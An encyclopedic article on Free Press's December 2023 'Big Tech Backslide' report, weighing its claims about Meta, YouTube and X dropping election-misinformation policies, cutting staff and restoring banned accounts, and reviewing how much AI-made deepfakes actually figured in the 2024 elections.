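# Free Press's "Big Tech Backslide" report on social media platforms and the 2024 elections

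## Free Press, Nora Benavidez and the promises platforms made before 2023

*Big Tech Backslide* is a report on social media and elections that the US advocacy group Free Press published on 7 December 2023. Its author, the lawyer Nora Benavidez, reviewed a year of decisions at Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram), Google's YouTube and X (called Twitter until July 2023). She concluded that all three had pulled back from protecting their users as a presidential election approached. In announcing the report, Free Press (2023) counted 17 dropped policies and more than 40,000 lost jobs, named X as the worst offender, and urged the companies to change course in time for the February 2024 primaries. MediaPost's *Report Blasts Social Platforms For Changing Course On Misinformation, Political Ads* (2023) quoted Free Press's charge that the companies had "deprioritized content moderation and other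 user trust and safety protections".

Content moderation means deciding which posts a platform removes, labels, shows to fewer people or leaves alone. Stepnick (2022) surveyed the platforms' election rules for the fact-checking site PolitiFact and found that they generally answer misinformation by taking a post down, reducing its visibility or adding context. Trust and safety teams write and enforce a platform's rules against abuse, deception and other harm. An election-integrity policy is a rule about political advertising or about false claims on voting, candidates or results. Free Press calls it a "rollback" when a company removes or weakens any protective policy. The report also covers generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, and deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated or altered recordings or pictures of a person, usually made with AI.

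The media scholar Robert McChesney, the journalist John Nichols and the activist Josh Silver founded Free Press in 2003. For years its best-known cause was net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should carry all traffic on equal terms. Free Press' *About* page now lists wider aims, including press freedom, racial equity in the media, fighting hate and misinformation, and holding technology companies accountable. Its advocacy arm, Free Press Action, is a separate nonprofit of a type that US law allows to lobby more freely. Neither body takes money from business, government or political parties, according to Free Press' *Media Kit*, which also describes the group as nonpartisan. Free Press has no connection with The Free Press, a news outlet, but the two are confused often enough that Benavidez (2023) opened her testimony to Canadian members of parliament by distinguishing them.

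Benavidez, senior counsel and director of digital justice and civil rights at Free Press, previously worked mostly in free-speech law. According to Free Press' *Nora Benavidez* page, she ran the US free-expression programs of the writers' organization PEN America, led its First Amendment lawsuit against Donald Trump, and litigated voting-rights cases at the American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia. Her background is relevant to the dispute over her report because opponents of content moderation tend to present themselves as defenders of free speech.

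### The measures of 2020 and 2021

The safeguards at issue date from the winter after the 2020 presidential election, when Trump and many of his supporters falsely claimed that the Democrats had stolen it. Free Press calls this claim the Big Lie.

Platforms began by labelling false claims about the election. X attached warnings to many of Trump's false posts in late 2020, as Dale (2022) recounted for CNN in *Twitter says it has quit taking action against lies about the 2020 election*. Facebook labelled posts that misrepresented the election or the count, according to Rosen (2021) in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*. YouTube then announced in *Supporting the 2020 U.S. election* (2020) that it would remove new videos alleging that widespread fraud or errors had changed the outcome. The announcement came on 9 December 2020, the day after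 the deadline by which states had to settle their results. More than a week later, the Tech Transparency Project still found violations all over the site, as it reported in *Broken Promises* (2020).

Four weeks after YouTube's announcement, on 6 January 2021, a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol. Two days later, Twitter, now X, permanently suspended Trump over two posts. In one he wrote that his voters would not "be disrespected or treated unfairly", and in the other that he would not attend the inauguration. Neither post explicitly called for violence, but Twitter (2021) based its decision on how his followers were likely to read them after the attack. The company also suspended more than 70,000 accounts that promoted QAnon, a far-right conspiracy theory, although Los Angeles Times' *Twitter blocks 70,000 QAnon accounts after U.S. Capitol riot* (2021) noted that one person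 often ran many of them.

Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely on 7 January, later setting the term at two years, and kept its pause on all political advertising. Two of its vice presidents, Rosen and Bickert (2021), announced in *Our Preparations Ahead of Inauguration Day* that the company would now remove posts containing the phrase "stop the steal" but would still allow "robust conversations related to the election outcome". Posts that repeated the claim behind the slogan could therefore stay up, but Facebook promoted accurate information and labelled posts that tried to discredit the result.

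Some of these measures did not last long. X had a civic-integrity policy under which it labelled false claims about the 2020 result, limited their spread and suspended repeat offenders. In January 2022 a company spokesperson told CNN that X had not applied the policy to such claims since March 2021 because it was meant for use during an election and this one was over. Dale pointed out that the published policy contained no such exception. Companies also treated these claims differently. That same week, YouTube took down a Senate candidate's advertisement for claiming that Democrats had "rigged" the election, while it stayed up on his Facebook page.

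Facebook, for its part, had always regarded some of its measures as temporary. Rosen described emergency "break the glass" steps, such as limiting the reach of live videos about the election, and explained that the company had switched some of them off as warning signs faded. Frances Haugen, a former employee who leaked thousands of internal documents, told Congress that it had done so too soon after the vote. Rosen called it "absurd" to blame the attack on the timing of one item in a long list, and pointed to a safety and security workforce of more than 40,000 people. (The number has nothing to do with the similar count of lost jobs in the 2023 report.)

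Part of the retreat that Benavidez described in *Big Tech Backslide* in 2023 had begun almost two years earlier, and at X it had begun under the previous management. In September 2022 The Washington Post still listed X among the platforms that banned claims of a rigged 2020 election, and Free Press' *Tech Companies Are Refusing to Crack Down on Election Lies* (2022) repeated this. X's written rules did ban such claims, but by the company's own account it was not enforcing the ban.

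### "Empty Promises"

Free Press is a founding member of Change the Terms, a coalition of about 60 civil-rights and consumer groups that formed in response to the deadly neo-Nazi march in Charlottesville, Virginia, in 2017. In April 2022 the coalition began a campaign for the midterm elections. Free Press' *60 Civil-Society Groups Call on Big Tech to 'Fix the Feed'* (2022) lists the coalition's demands that platforms stop promoting the most incendiary content, protect users equally in every language, and disclose how their business and moderation work. The coalition turned these demands into 15 specific reforms and spent the summer pressing Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, in meetings and letters, to adopt them.

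*Empty Promises*, which Free Press published on 27 October 2022 with Benavidez as lead author, graded the four companies on those reforms. The researchers read each company's terms of service, policies and election announcements, and judged whether a stated policy met each reform, referred to it incompletely or failed to meet it. They then looked for posts that appeared to break the rules but had stayed up. The report found that Meta fully met two of the 15 demands, TikTok one, and X and YouTube none. In the selection of grades, a question mark means Free Press found that a company had disclosed too little for a proper assessment.

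| Reform | Meta | TikTok | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban calls to arms | Meets | Meets | Insufficient | Insufficient |
| Use outside fact-checkers for political ads | Meets | No political ads | No political ads | Insufficient |
| Put temporary brakes on posts that spread very fast | Insufficient (?) | Insufficient (?) | Insufficient (?) | Insufficient (?) |
| Hire more human moderators across languages | Insufficient (?) | Insufficient (?) | Insufficient | Fails |
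| End exceptions for "newsworthy" or "public interest" posts | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Disclose how algorithms serve the business and what they amplify | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The exceptions for prominent people drew some of the sharpest criticism. X had labelled but not deleted a post by the Missouri Senate candidate Eric Greitens that Free Press read as a threat of violence. Other examples concerned slow or incomplete enforcement. Facebook took 11 months to act on a Spanish-language post that glorified white supremacists, although it had already acted on the English version. TikTok removed the account of a man who posted false claims of election fraud, but he returned under variations of the same name.

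The scores deserve some caution because Free Press helped write the 15 demands, graded the companies on them, and had the coalition's leaders review the text before publication. A low score means that a company had not adopted the advocates' demands, not necessarily that it had broken its own promises. The examples of bad posts prove that enforcement sometimes failed, but nobody outside the companies could tell how often. Free Press described much of its comparison as inconclusive and blamed the companies' secrecy. At least one grade looks generous. Meta earned full marks for fact-checking political ads, yet Stepnick had found that Facebook exempted politicians' own campaign ads from fact-checks, and Free Press itself cited research in which Meta approved ads containing election falsehoods.

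The companies conceded little. *The social media platforms, the 'Big Lie,' and the coming elections* (2022), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), collected their replies a month before publication. YouTube said it enforced its policies "continuously", X promised vigilance, TikTok said it shared the coalition's goals, and Facebook declined to comment. YouTube's executives had been more forthcoming at a private meeting on 26 August 2022, where they assured the coalition that theirs was "the only platform that continues to ban and take down 'Big Lie' content". YouTube kept to that assurance for about nine months.

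In *Empty Promises* (2022), Free Press dismissed the platforms' policies as hollow, yet a year later, in *Big Tech Backslide*, it counted the loss of such policies as a danger to democracy. The two positions are compatible, since a published rule at least gives outsiders something to hold a company to, and YouTube did remove tens of thousands of videos under its ban. But if the rules were as poorly enforced as *Empty Promises* says, the number of rules a company later dropped is at best a rough guide to how much protection its users lost.

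### The pressures of 2023

When *Empty Promises* came out, Elon Musk was about to complete his $44 billion purchase of X. Free Press' *ICYMI* (2022) warned that he was reportedly planning to dismiss most of the staff and might restore the accounts of politicians the company had banned. Over the following year he became the most visible cause of the industry's change of direction, but not the only one. Meta and other large technology companies were cutting costs, and their mass layoffs included people on the teams that dealt with false information.

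Political pressure pushed the platforms the same way, as Republicans and their allies accused them of censoring conservatives at the government's request. In testimony to a US Senate committee in May, Siegel (2023) made a strong version of this charge, calling the effort against disinformation "a sprawling leviathan" through which the government sought total control of the internet. On 4 July a federal judge in Missouri v. Biden restricted contact between Biden administration officials and the platforms over certain kinds of content, but the Supreme Court put the order on hold in September. Academics who studied misinformation faced lawsuits and a congressional inquiry. Benavidez (2023), in *The Era of Big Tech Minimalism*, argued that the July ruling gave the companies cover for a retreat they were already making.

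By then other observers were describing that retreat too. On 2 June YouTube had dropped its ban on false claims about the 2020 election, explaining in *An update on our approach to US election misinformation* (2023) that the rule risked curtailing political speech without meaningfully reducing violence. Within two weeks CJR had published *The tech platforms have surrendered in the fight over election-related misinformation* (2023). Later that month Kreiss and Barrett (2023), two scholars at the University of North Carolina, made a similar argument in *Platforms are Abandoning U.S. Democracy*. They credited the platforms with acting as gatekeepers for democracy in 2020 and faulted them for letting Trump back while he was still disputing the result. Meta's public position had not changed. A spokesperson told CNN (2023) that summer that protecting the 2024 elections was one of the company's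 top priorities.

In August The Washington Post reported that social media companies were "receding from their role as watchdogs against political misinformation" because of layoffs, the legal fight and Musk. The conservative blog Hot Air reposted the story with evident satisfaction in *Bummer?* (2023), and Sullum (2023) objected to the newspaper's alarm in *The Washington Post Says Democracy Demands Less Freedom of Speech*. People who welcomed the change and people who feared it described it in much the same way, which is fairly good evidence that it was real.

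Two more accounts appeared in September. Shahi (2023), in *Protecting Democracy Online in 2024 and Beyond*, a report for the think tank Center for American Progress, found that the big companies had abandoned protections from 2020 and cut trust and safety staff, leaving them less prepared "than perhaps ever before". Chopra and Pigman (2023) covered the same subject for the news agency AFP in *Tech giants roll back misinformation curbs ahead of 2024 polls*. Their article, which NDTV (2023) also carried, quotes Benavidez on "a significant rollback in concrete measures companies once had in place". These sources were not all independent, since the Center for American Progress and Free Press were both on the steering committee of Change the Terms.

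*Big Tech Backslide*, published in December 2023, would therefore have been familiar in its argument to readers who had followed the subject that year. Benavidez added an inventory of the year's changes at three companies, with totals for policies and jobs, and a list of remedies with a deadline.

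## Free Press's case: dropped policies, layoffs and restored accounts

Benavidez argued that three changes made one another worse. The companies dropped rules against false and hateful posts, laid off many of the people who enforced the remaining ones, and restored banned accounts. She expected voters in 2024 to see more lies about candidates, more posts discouraging them from voting, and more false images of polling places. In the announcement, Free Press quoted her on the "reckless decisions" of Musk and of Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. MediaPost quoted a passage of the report in which she described a "toxic online environment" that "anti-democracy forces, white supremacists and other bad actors" could exploit.

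Trump's return to Facebook shows how the changes could combine. Wenn (2023), who reviewed the platforms' election rules for PolitiFact, explained that Meta's fact-checking program did not cover active politicians, including Trump. Once Meta lifted his suspension, he could repeat the stolen-election claim without the warning that fact-checkers might have attached to the same claim from an ordinary user. Meta did not have to drop a rule for this to happen, because the exemption already existed.

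### What counts as a rollback

Benavidez examined the companies' decisions over roughly a year. These can show that a rule was dropped, and when, but not how much more false content people saw as a result. She defined a rollback broadly, including changes to rules on COVID-19 and hate as well as elections. In *Testimony of Nora Benavidez, Free Press* (2023), her written statement to Canada's House of Commons on the day the report was published, Benavidez added that all three companies had weakened their privacy policies to give AI tools access to user data.

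The table lists policy changes that Benavidez or Free Press criticized in the report, its announcement or the testimony. Most of the dates come from the *Social Media Election Policy Tracker*, a timeline maintained by Pitt Cyber, a University of Pittsburgh institute.

| Company | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| X | Stopped enforcing its COVID-19 misinformation policy | November 2022 |
| X | Disbanded its Trust and Safety Council, a group of outside advisers | December 2022 |
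| X | Accepted political ads again | January 2023, with a new policy in August |
| Meta | Let political ads claim that the 2020 election was stolen | November 2022 |
| YouTube | Allowed videos making false claims about the 2020 election | June 2023 |
| All three | Weakened privacy policies to give AI tools access to user data | Year to December 2023 |

Half of these changes date from the last weeks of 2022, although the report describes what the companies did "in 2023". Pitt Cyber says Meta changed its ad policy "quietly", which may explain why MediaPost still listed the change among recent decisions a year later. The change was in effect for the 2024 election either way, but its date matters for the claim that the companies retreated as that election approached, because Meta relaxed the rule two years before the vote.

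The count also includes only removals. According to Pitt Cyber, in 2023 Google opened its Ads Transparency Center, and X announced certification and disclosure requirements for political advertisers and updated its civic-integrity policy to address election misinformation. These additions may not make up for the policies that were dropped, but the total of 17 dropped policies across three companies doesn't show how strong each company's rules were at the end of the year.

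Five months before the report came out, Wenn's PolitiFact review of YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta found that most of their policies on election misinformation had not changed since the 2022 midterms. This looks like the opposite of Free Press's finding, but most of the difference is probably due to scope. PolitiFact looked only at rules on election misinformation, so it did not count the end of X's COVID-19 policy or the return of banned users. It also published its review in July, before X announced its new advertising policy.

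But Wenn was not reassuring about enforcement. An analysis for the Associated Press found that X was doing little about false claims, even though its written election guidelines had not changed since August 2022. A count of dropped policies would therefore miss this failure. After a televised town hall with Trump on 10 May 2023, the ten most widely shared posts promoting a "rigged election" story were reposted more than 43,000 times. None carried a correction from Community Notes, X's system in which users write and rate notes on one another's posts.

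Two months after the report, *Digital Risks to the 2024 Elections*, a New York University study (Barrett, Hendrix and Richard-Carvajal, 2024), reached the same general conclusion, that Meta, YouTube and X had retreated from their election commitments.

### The changes at YouTube, Meta and X

YouTube's decision of 2 June 2023 best fits the word "rollback" because the company publicly ended an explicit ban. The change applied only to claims about past elections. Wenn noted that YouTube would still remove false information about when, where and how people could vote, and would still favor authoritative sources in its search results. Benavidez told PolitiFact that the decision "threatens our democracy" and that YouTube should reverse it.

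Some evidence suggests that the ban had an effect beyond YouTube. Researchers at New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics tracked election content from YouTube that people reposted on X. In the two weeks from 8 December 2020, around the time YouTube introduced the ban, the proportion of false content fell below 20 percent for the first time since the election. It fell again after YouTube announced in January that it would expel channels after three violations, and was around 5 percent by Inauguration Day. Megan Brown, the senior researcher, told Wenn that the study could not confirm that YouTube's policy had caused the drop. X was suspending Trump and tens of thousands of QAnon accounts in the same weeks, which alone could have removed many of the people who shared such videos.

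Meta's new advertising rule allowed campaigns to run ads claiming that the 2020 election was stolen. An ad can spread that claim further than an ordinary post because the advertiser can pay to reach people who don't follow the account. But in its fact sheet for the 2022 midterms, Meta said it would prohibit ads that discouraged voting or questioned the legitimacy of the upcoming vote's outcome.

Free Press also complained that platforms had limited what fact-checkers could do. According to Pitt Cyber, Meta introduced controls in September 2023 that let users opt out of its fact-checking program. The Tech Oversight Project (2023), an advocacy group critical of the industry, pointed out that during its layoffs Meta had also abandoned a tool that would have let news agencies and experts add comments at the top of questionable articles.

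Benavidez criticized X most harshly, writing that Musk "has destroyed almost everything that once made the platform worthwhile". The company stopped enforcing its COVID-19 policy on 23 November 2022 and recorded the change on its transparency page, according to Fox Business' *Twitter ends COVID-19 misinformation policy after Musk promises 'general amnesty'*. In April 2023 it weakened its policies against misgendering people, a change that Axios' *Big Tech rolls back misinformation measures ahead of 2024* (2023) listed among the industry's reversals.

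X's return to political advertising is harder to judge. The company had refused such ads since 2019, a stricter position than Meta or Google ever held, so accepting them again brought it closer to its competitors. Its US rules still prohibited misleading election content in ads. The risk depended heavily on whether X would enforce that prohibition, and it had lost much of its staff by the time it published the new policy in August 2023.

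### The return of banned accounts

Four weeks after buying X, Musk announced a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts. Benavidez wrote that Musk had swiftly restored thousands of them, including some belonging to "prominent hate superspreaders". The number may have been much larger, as Thai PBS World, citing the technology newsletter Platformer, reported that X had begun reinstating roughly 62,000 accounts in an operation its staff called "the Big Bang". That figure does not show how many of the users had spread hate or election falsehoods rather than broken other rules.

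Trump got all three accounts back within about four months. X lifted its ban in November 2022, Meta announced his return in January 2023, and YouTube followed in March. Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, kept a dated list of such decisions. It recorded Trump's first new Facebook post on 17 March. It also recorded that in June Instagram restored the account of Robert F. Kennedy Jr., whom it had banned in 2021 for breaking its COVID-19 rules.

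Free Press had opposed Trump's return from the start. In *Meta Bears Full Responsibility for Any Harm Resulting from Its Reckless Decision*, Free Press co-chief executive Jessica J. González argued that he had repeatedly violated Meta's rules before his suspension, and that fairness required the company to hold him to the same rules as everyone else. Her objection is strongest as a complaint about special treatment. It is less clear that Meta went back on a policy, because Facebook had set his suspension at two years and restored him when the term ran out, whereas X had called its ban permanent.

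Meta explained that it restored Kennedy's account because he was now an active candidate for president. A company might do this for reasons other than indifference or profit, since voters have an interest in hearing from candidates, including those who say false things. That interest grows as an election approaches, but so does the harm a candidate can do with a false claim about voting. Free Press gave more weight to the harm and wanted politicians to follow the same rules as other users, which would have allowed companies to suspend a candidate who broke them.

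### Why TikTok complicates the count

The 17 rollbacks all took place at Meta, X and YouTube, so the count leaves out TikTok, which Free Press had graded alongside them a year earlier. Wenn described a 2022 experiment in which the campaign group Global Witness and New York University's Cybersecurity for Democracy team used dummy accounts to submit ads containing election disinformation to TikTok, Facebook and YouTube. The ads gave the wrong election date or encouraged people to vote twice, for example. TikTok, which bans political advertising, accepted 90 percent of them. Facebook accepted about 20 percent of the ads in English and half of those in Spanish. YouTube rejected every ad and blocked the account.

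Meta fairly objected that the researchers had tested a very small sample, and the experiment covered only ads, not ordinary videos or posts. But TikTok's problem persisted. *Watchdog says TikTok approved ads with election misinformation* (Ortutay, 2024) reported on another test shortly before the presidential election. A TikTok spokesman acknowledged that the company had wrongly approved four ads at the first stage of moderation, but said none of them ran.

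Pitt Cyber's timeline lists no dropped TikTok policy for 2023, so by that measure TikTok would have a better record than YouTube. In the ad test, however, YouTube did better than TikTok. YouTube's later policy change did not affect the rules tested, because the company continued to forbid false information about voting procedures.

### More than 40,000 jobs

Press accounts of the report divided the lost jobs into more than 20,000 at Meta, about 12,600 at Alphabet, the parent company of Google and YouTube, and 7,000 at X. These are company-wide totals that include people who had nothing to do with moderation. Free Press said only that "many" of the losses were on trust and safety teams, but the prominence of the total could lead readers to think that all 40,000 were moderators.

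Benavidez's total varied. The announcement put it at more than 40,000 employees and contractors. Her written testimony that day said "nearly 41,000" employees, but she said "nearly 40,000" when speaking to the committee. Rounding probably explains the difference, since the three company figures add up to 39,600 if Meta cut exactly 20,000 jobs and 40,600 if it cut 21,000. The written testimony also used "employees" loosely, since a footnote refers to contractors from Accenture and Cognizant who had worked on services for YouTube.

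Some of the cuts came before 2023. The Tech Oversight Project counted more than 21,000 layoffs at Meta since November 2022, and its *Major Social Media Platforms Amplifying Voter Suppression, Undermining Democracy* (2024) cites press reports of layoffs at the company in both 2022 and 2023. Meta announced about 11,000 of them in November 2022, just outside the "last year" that Benavidez referred to in Canada.

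Reporters identified far fewer cuts among the people at Meta who dealt with harmful content. Wenn, drawing on CNBC's reporting, listed about 200 content moderators, more than 100 positions related to trust, integrity and responsibility, and at least 16 members of an Instagram well-being group. These cuts equal about 1.5 percent of the 21,000. The 200 moderators may not have been Meta employees. NBC News, in an article reposted by Recruiting News Network, reported that Meta's main moderation subcontractor in Africa was cutting 200 people that same month. These were probably the same workers.

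Even a small number of cuts can seriously damage a specialized team. According to Pitt Cyber's timeline, a Senate committee reported in June 2023 that Meta had laid off 80 percent of the staff working on election issues. According to a committee letter from the same month, YouTube had only one global policy lead for misinformation left. If those accounts are right, they are better evidence for Free Press's argument than the 40,000 total, because they concern the people who would have handled false claims about an election. Jigsaw, a Google unit that builds moderation tools, also reportedly lost at least a third of its workforce.

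The figures for staff losses at X are not quite consistent. According to press accounts of the report, X lost 7,000 people, or 82 percent of its staff. According to Fortune (2023), X had about 7,500 employees when Musk took over, and roughly 5,000 of them had left by January 2023. A loss of 7,000 would have been 93 percent of that staff, while 82 percent would have been 6,150 people. Both numbers could be right if X started with about 8,500 workers, which is possible if the count included some contractors. Pitt Cyber lists an April 2023 Business Insider report that X had fired 80 percent of its staff, so the percentage seems more reliable than the 7,000. Fortune's figure of 5,000 includes people who resigned as well as those who were fired.

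At X, unlike at Meta, there is direct evidence of deep cuts to moderation, although the first round of layoffs mostly spared moderators. Yoel Roth, then head of trust and safety, wrote that the layoffs of 4 November 2022 affected 15 percent of his organization, compared with about half of the company, and that front-line moderators were affected least. He soon resigned. X then cut many of its contractors. Almost all of its moderators were contractors, although not all contractors were moderators, according to Fortune (2022). The initial layoffs also eliminated a curation team of about 150 people, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2022).

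X cut election staff in September 2023. According to Pitt Cyber, it cut half of its election integrity team, including the leadership. Musk made a broader claim in a post quoted in Politico's *Musk ousts X team curbing election disinformation*, accusing the team of "undermining election integrity" and confirming that "they're gone". Two days earlier, the European Union's digital chief had named X as the platform with the most falsehoods.

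### Pressure on researchers

The report also warned that outsiders were losing the ability to check what the platforms were doing. Benavidez gave examples in her Canadian testimony. Facebook cut off New York University's Ad Observatory in 2021 after months of research into the platform's political ads. X priced its API, which lets software collect posts in bulk, so high that most researchers could no longer use it. She also said that the major platforms required university researchers to tell them in advance what they planned to publish, which in effect let a company reject studies it expected to dislike.

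This limited access to data helps explain why Free Press relied on counting policies and jobs. Anyone can read a company's rules or a layoff announcement, but measuring how many people saw a false claim before and after a rule change requires data that the companies control. The same restrictions made it hard for critics to prove harm and for anyone else to show that the critics were exaggerating it.

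Benavidez told the committee that politicians were adding to the pressure. Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, had demanded documents from leading academics he accused of suppressing conservative speech. She said researchers had retreated from their work as a result. Her proposals to the Canadians included a tax on online advertising to fund local and noncommercial journalism, which was not among the recommendations in the report's announcement.

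In the report Benavidez called X's lawsuits against two watchdog groups Musk's "most troubling" moves. In the summer of 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which had accused X of leaving up racist, homophobic and antisemitic posts by paying subscribers. X claimed that the group had broken X's terms of service when gathering public posts. In November X sued Media Matters over reports that ads from large brands had appeared beside antisemitic posts and white nationalist hashtags. Benavidez feared that other researchers would drop their investigations to avoid becoming targets. Her written testimony also accused the Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil-rights group, of giving in to Musk's threats, but she did not name the group in her spoken remarks.

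In March 2024 Charles Breyer, a federal judge in California, dismissed X's case against CCDH, concluding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech. X appealed. In August 2024 Reed O'Connor, a federal judge in Texas, allowed X's case against Media Matters to proceed. CCDH, at least, kept investigating platforms. In June 2026 it published an analysis of nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress, as The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reported. That is some evidence against the most pessimistic version of Benavidez's warning, but CCDH is well known and can afford to fight a lawsuit, so it is not the kind of researcher she thought most likely to give up.

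## What the report said about generative AI, and what elections since have shown

Most of *Big Tech Backslide* is about how companies handle posts in general, however people make them, and little of it is about generative AI. Benavidez warned that deepfakes and AI-written text would mislead voters, and objected that companies had loosened their privacy policies to supply AI tools with data. She also doubted that automated moderation could replace dismissed staff, and asked lawmakers for guardrails. When it announced the report, Free Press listed five threats to the coming elections and 11 recommendations. One of the threats explicitly concerned AI, and one of the recommendations mentioned it.

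Reporters nevertheless cited its figures in stories about deepfakes. An Associated Press article in Fortune (2023), published three weeks after the report, mentioned the 17 dropped policies alongside experts' predictions for 2024. One of them, the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, imagined fake footage of President Biden being rushed to a hospital, or of bombings that never happened. The fear was that convincing fakes would become cheap to make just as platforms had fewer people to catch them.

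### Deepfakes, personal data and legal guardrails

Free Press expected deepfakes and other AI-made material to mislead voters about the candidates and their positions. A fake recording can turn voters against a candidate for something the candidate never said, and a text generator can produce many versions of the same false story. The announcement gave no estimate of how much of this material to expect, so the warning is hard to test.

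Benavidez's complaint about privacy had less to do with elections. Her example involved YouTube and Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini. Gizmodo reported that Google had changed its privacy policy so that it could use publicly available information to train "AI models", and that the new policy named Bard. The old policy already allowed such training for "language models" and named only Google Translate, so the change broadened an existing permission. People may reasonably object to this, but using their public comments to train a chatbot does not make them easier to deceive about a candidate.

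The stronger link to elections is targeting. In her evidence to the Canadian committee, published on openparliament.ca, Benavidez asked for limits on data collection to protect people from discriminatory targeting with tailored content and ads. She also wanted a ban on algorithmic discrimination by services that use AI tools to target users. These tools choose who sees a message, which a person may well have written, rather than generating a deepfake.

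Three months before the report, Free Press's *How Tech Companies and Policymakers Can Fight AI Harms* (2023) supported a comprehensive federal privacy law and a ban on profiling that discriminates by age, race or sex in employment, housing, lending and online commerce. It also asked Congress to investigate voter suppression resulting from algorithmic discrimination. Such measures could make it harder to aim discouraging messages at a particular group of voters, but they would do little about a fake recording that an anonymous user posts publicly.

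### Making falsehoods and spreading them

In the New York University study of February 2024, Barrett and colleagues ranked the dangers more explicitly than Free Press had, putting the distribution of false, hateful and violent content on social media ahead of its creation with AI. They accepted that AI could make disinformation easier to produce and more believable, and included it among seven risks to the US elections. But they considered AI a "nascent" threat, whereas false claims on the big platforms had already helped cause the Capitol riot in 2021.

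Benavidez seems to have mostly agreed, since her report also concentrated on the platforms' retreat. Both reports asked companies to put more people back into moderation, but they differed on what to do about AI. Barrett and colleagues wanted AI companies to label everything their systems generate, find better ways to detect deceptive material, and set up a clearinghouse for identifying misleading video, audio and text. Free Press instead asked lawmakers for AI guardrails.

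The way falsehoods are made can affect how far they spread. If AI had produced fakes in very large numbers, a smaller moderation staff would have had more to review and would have missed more falsehoods, including those made without AI. Free Press's concern about AI therefore depended partly on the number of fakes.

### The February 2024 accord

On 16 February 2024, at the Munich Security Conference, 20 technology companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok and X, signed *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024). They agreed to take "reasonable precautions" to prevent people from using AI tools to disrupt elections (O'Brien and Swenson, *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*, 2024).

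Free Press objected that the companies had only made another promise. In its *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord*, Benavidez argued that companies commit to vague standards at every election and then don't fully meet them. "You can't simply tech around this problem," she said in remarks that Common Dreams published, and she called for human review, labeling and enforcement.

A week later, her colleague Timothy Karr was more specific in a fundraising email, *Big Tech's toothless agreement* (Karr, 2024). He pointed out that the accord did not ban political deepfakes or commit anyone to rebuilding an election team. He wanted proof that platforms were enforcing their rules, and a law requiring regular public reports on their AI tools and political-ad rules. He also made a bolder forecast than the one in the report's announcement, writing that social media would be "overrun with more disinformation than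 ever before" as deepfake tools became widely available.

Karr was right about what the accord left out, although a complete ban on political deepfakes would also have covered satire. Later that year Free Press joined a coalition letter asking for clear disclosure of AI-generated political content and a ban on deepfakes in political ads. By the eve of the election, Meta, Google, Snap and YouTube had told Free Press they planned to flag AI content meant to confuse or misinform people. Free Press did not list X, which had signed the accord, among these companies.

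A year after the signing, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, reviewed how the signatories, by then 27, had done in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). It concluded that voluntary commitments were "no substitute for enforceable regulations and external oversight", which supports Free Press's main objection. The accord may still have had an effect, because a small number of deepfakes could mean either that the companies' precautions worked or that few people tried.

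### AI content in the 2024 elections

The number did turn out to be small. PolitiFact concluded after the US vote that the expected "avalanche of AI-driven misinformation never materialized". False stories about vote counting, mail-in ballots and voting machines spread widely, but mostly through written posts and out-of-context videos and images. This matched the ranking of the risks by Paul Barrett, lead author of the New York University study, who told PolitiFact that generative AI "turned out not to be necessary to mislead voters".

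Researchers who counted cases in other countries found much the same. CIVICUS's *Future-Proofing Elections Against Deepfake Disinformation* cites two of the main studies. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, found 215 instances of deepfake election disinformation in the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, or about four per country. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed 78 political uses of AI collected by the magazine WIRED and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

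Both numbers cover only AI content that somebody noticed and recorded. WIRED collected cases that had come to journalists' attention, so the even split between deceptive and harmless uses may not hold for the rest. The panel's count probably excludes many fakes in private messaging groups. AI-written text is even harder to identify, and Free Press had worried about generative AI in general as well as deepfakes. But a fake video that reached millions of people would probably have attracted attention, so the low counts are fairly good evidence against the kind of flood Karr predicted.

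In its year-end account, Meta also reported that AI content on elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1 percent of all the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated. Outsiders could not check the figure. It also would not normally have included misleading AI videos posted by candidates, because Meta's fact-checking program exempted politicians.

Foreign governments experimented with AI more than these totals might suggest. The Atlantic Council (2024), a think tank, cited an August 2024 assessment by Microsoft's threat analysts that nearly all the state-backed groups they followed were trying to use AI. Many had then returned to techniques that had worked before, such as simple digital edits and misleading descriptions of real material. The Atlantic Council also expected that some AI-assisted operations were not yet known.

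American campaigns were cautious too. A study published by the Social Science Research Council, based on 20 interviews with political consultants, AI vendors, technology staff and others, found that the most feared uses had not appeared in large volumes. Several losing campaigns got widespread press coverage for using AI, including that of Shamaine Daniels, a Pennsylvania candidate who used a fully synthetic robocaller to call voters. Such coverage may have made the technology look more common and more effective than it was.

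### Whether AI content changed beliefs or votes

A low number of AI fakes does not rule out a large effect, because even one could matter if it is released at the right moment and people believe it. Slovakia is the usual example. Larry Norden of the Brennan Center told the Associated Press that AI-generated recordings imitated a liberal candidate's voice days before the country's 2023 election. His party lost, but showing that the recordings were responsible would require knowing how many people heard them, how many believed them, and how many of those would otherwise have voted for him.

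None of the 2024 counts measures how deepfakes affected people. The Atlantic Council judged that few deepfakes had the impact observers dreaded and that people treated most of them "more like memes than credible evidence". This is an informed opinion, not a measurement. A meme can also influence people without fooling them, since someone who knows a picture is fake may still think less of the person in it.

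In a December 2023 survey of 1,104 likely US voters for the New York University study, nearly nine in ten were at least somewhat confident that they could pick out false news, but the survey did not test whether they could.

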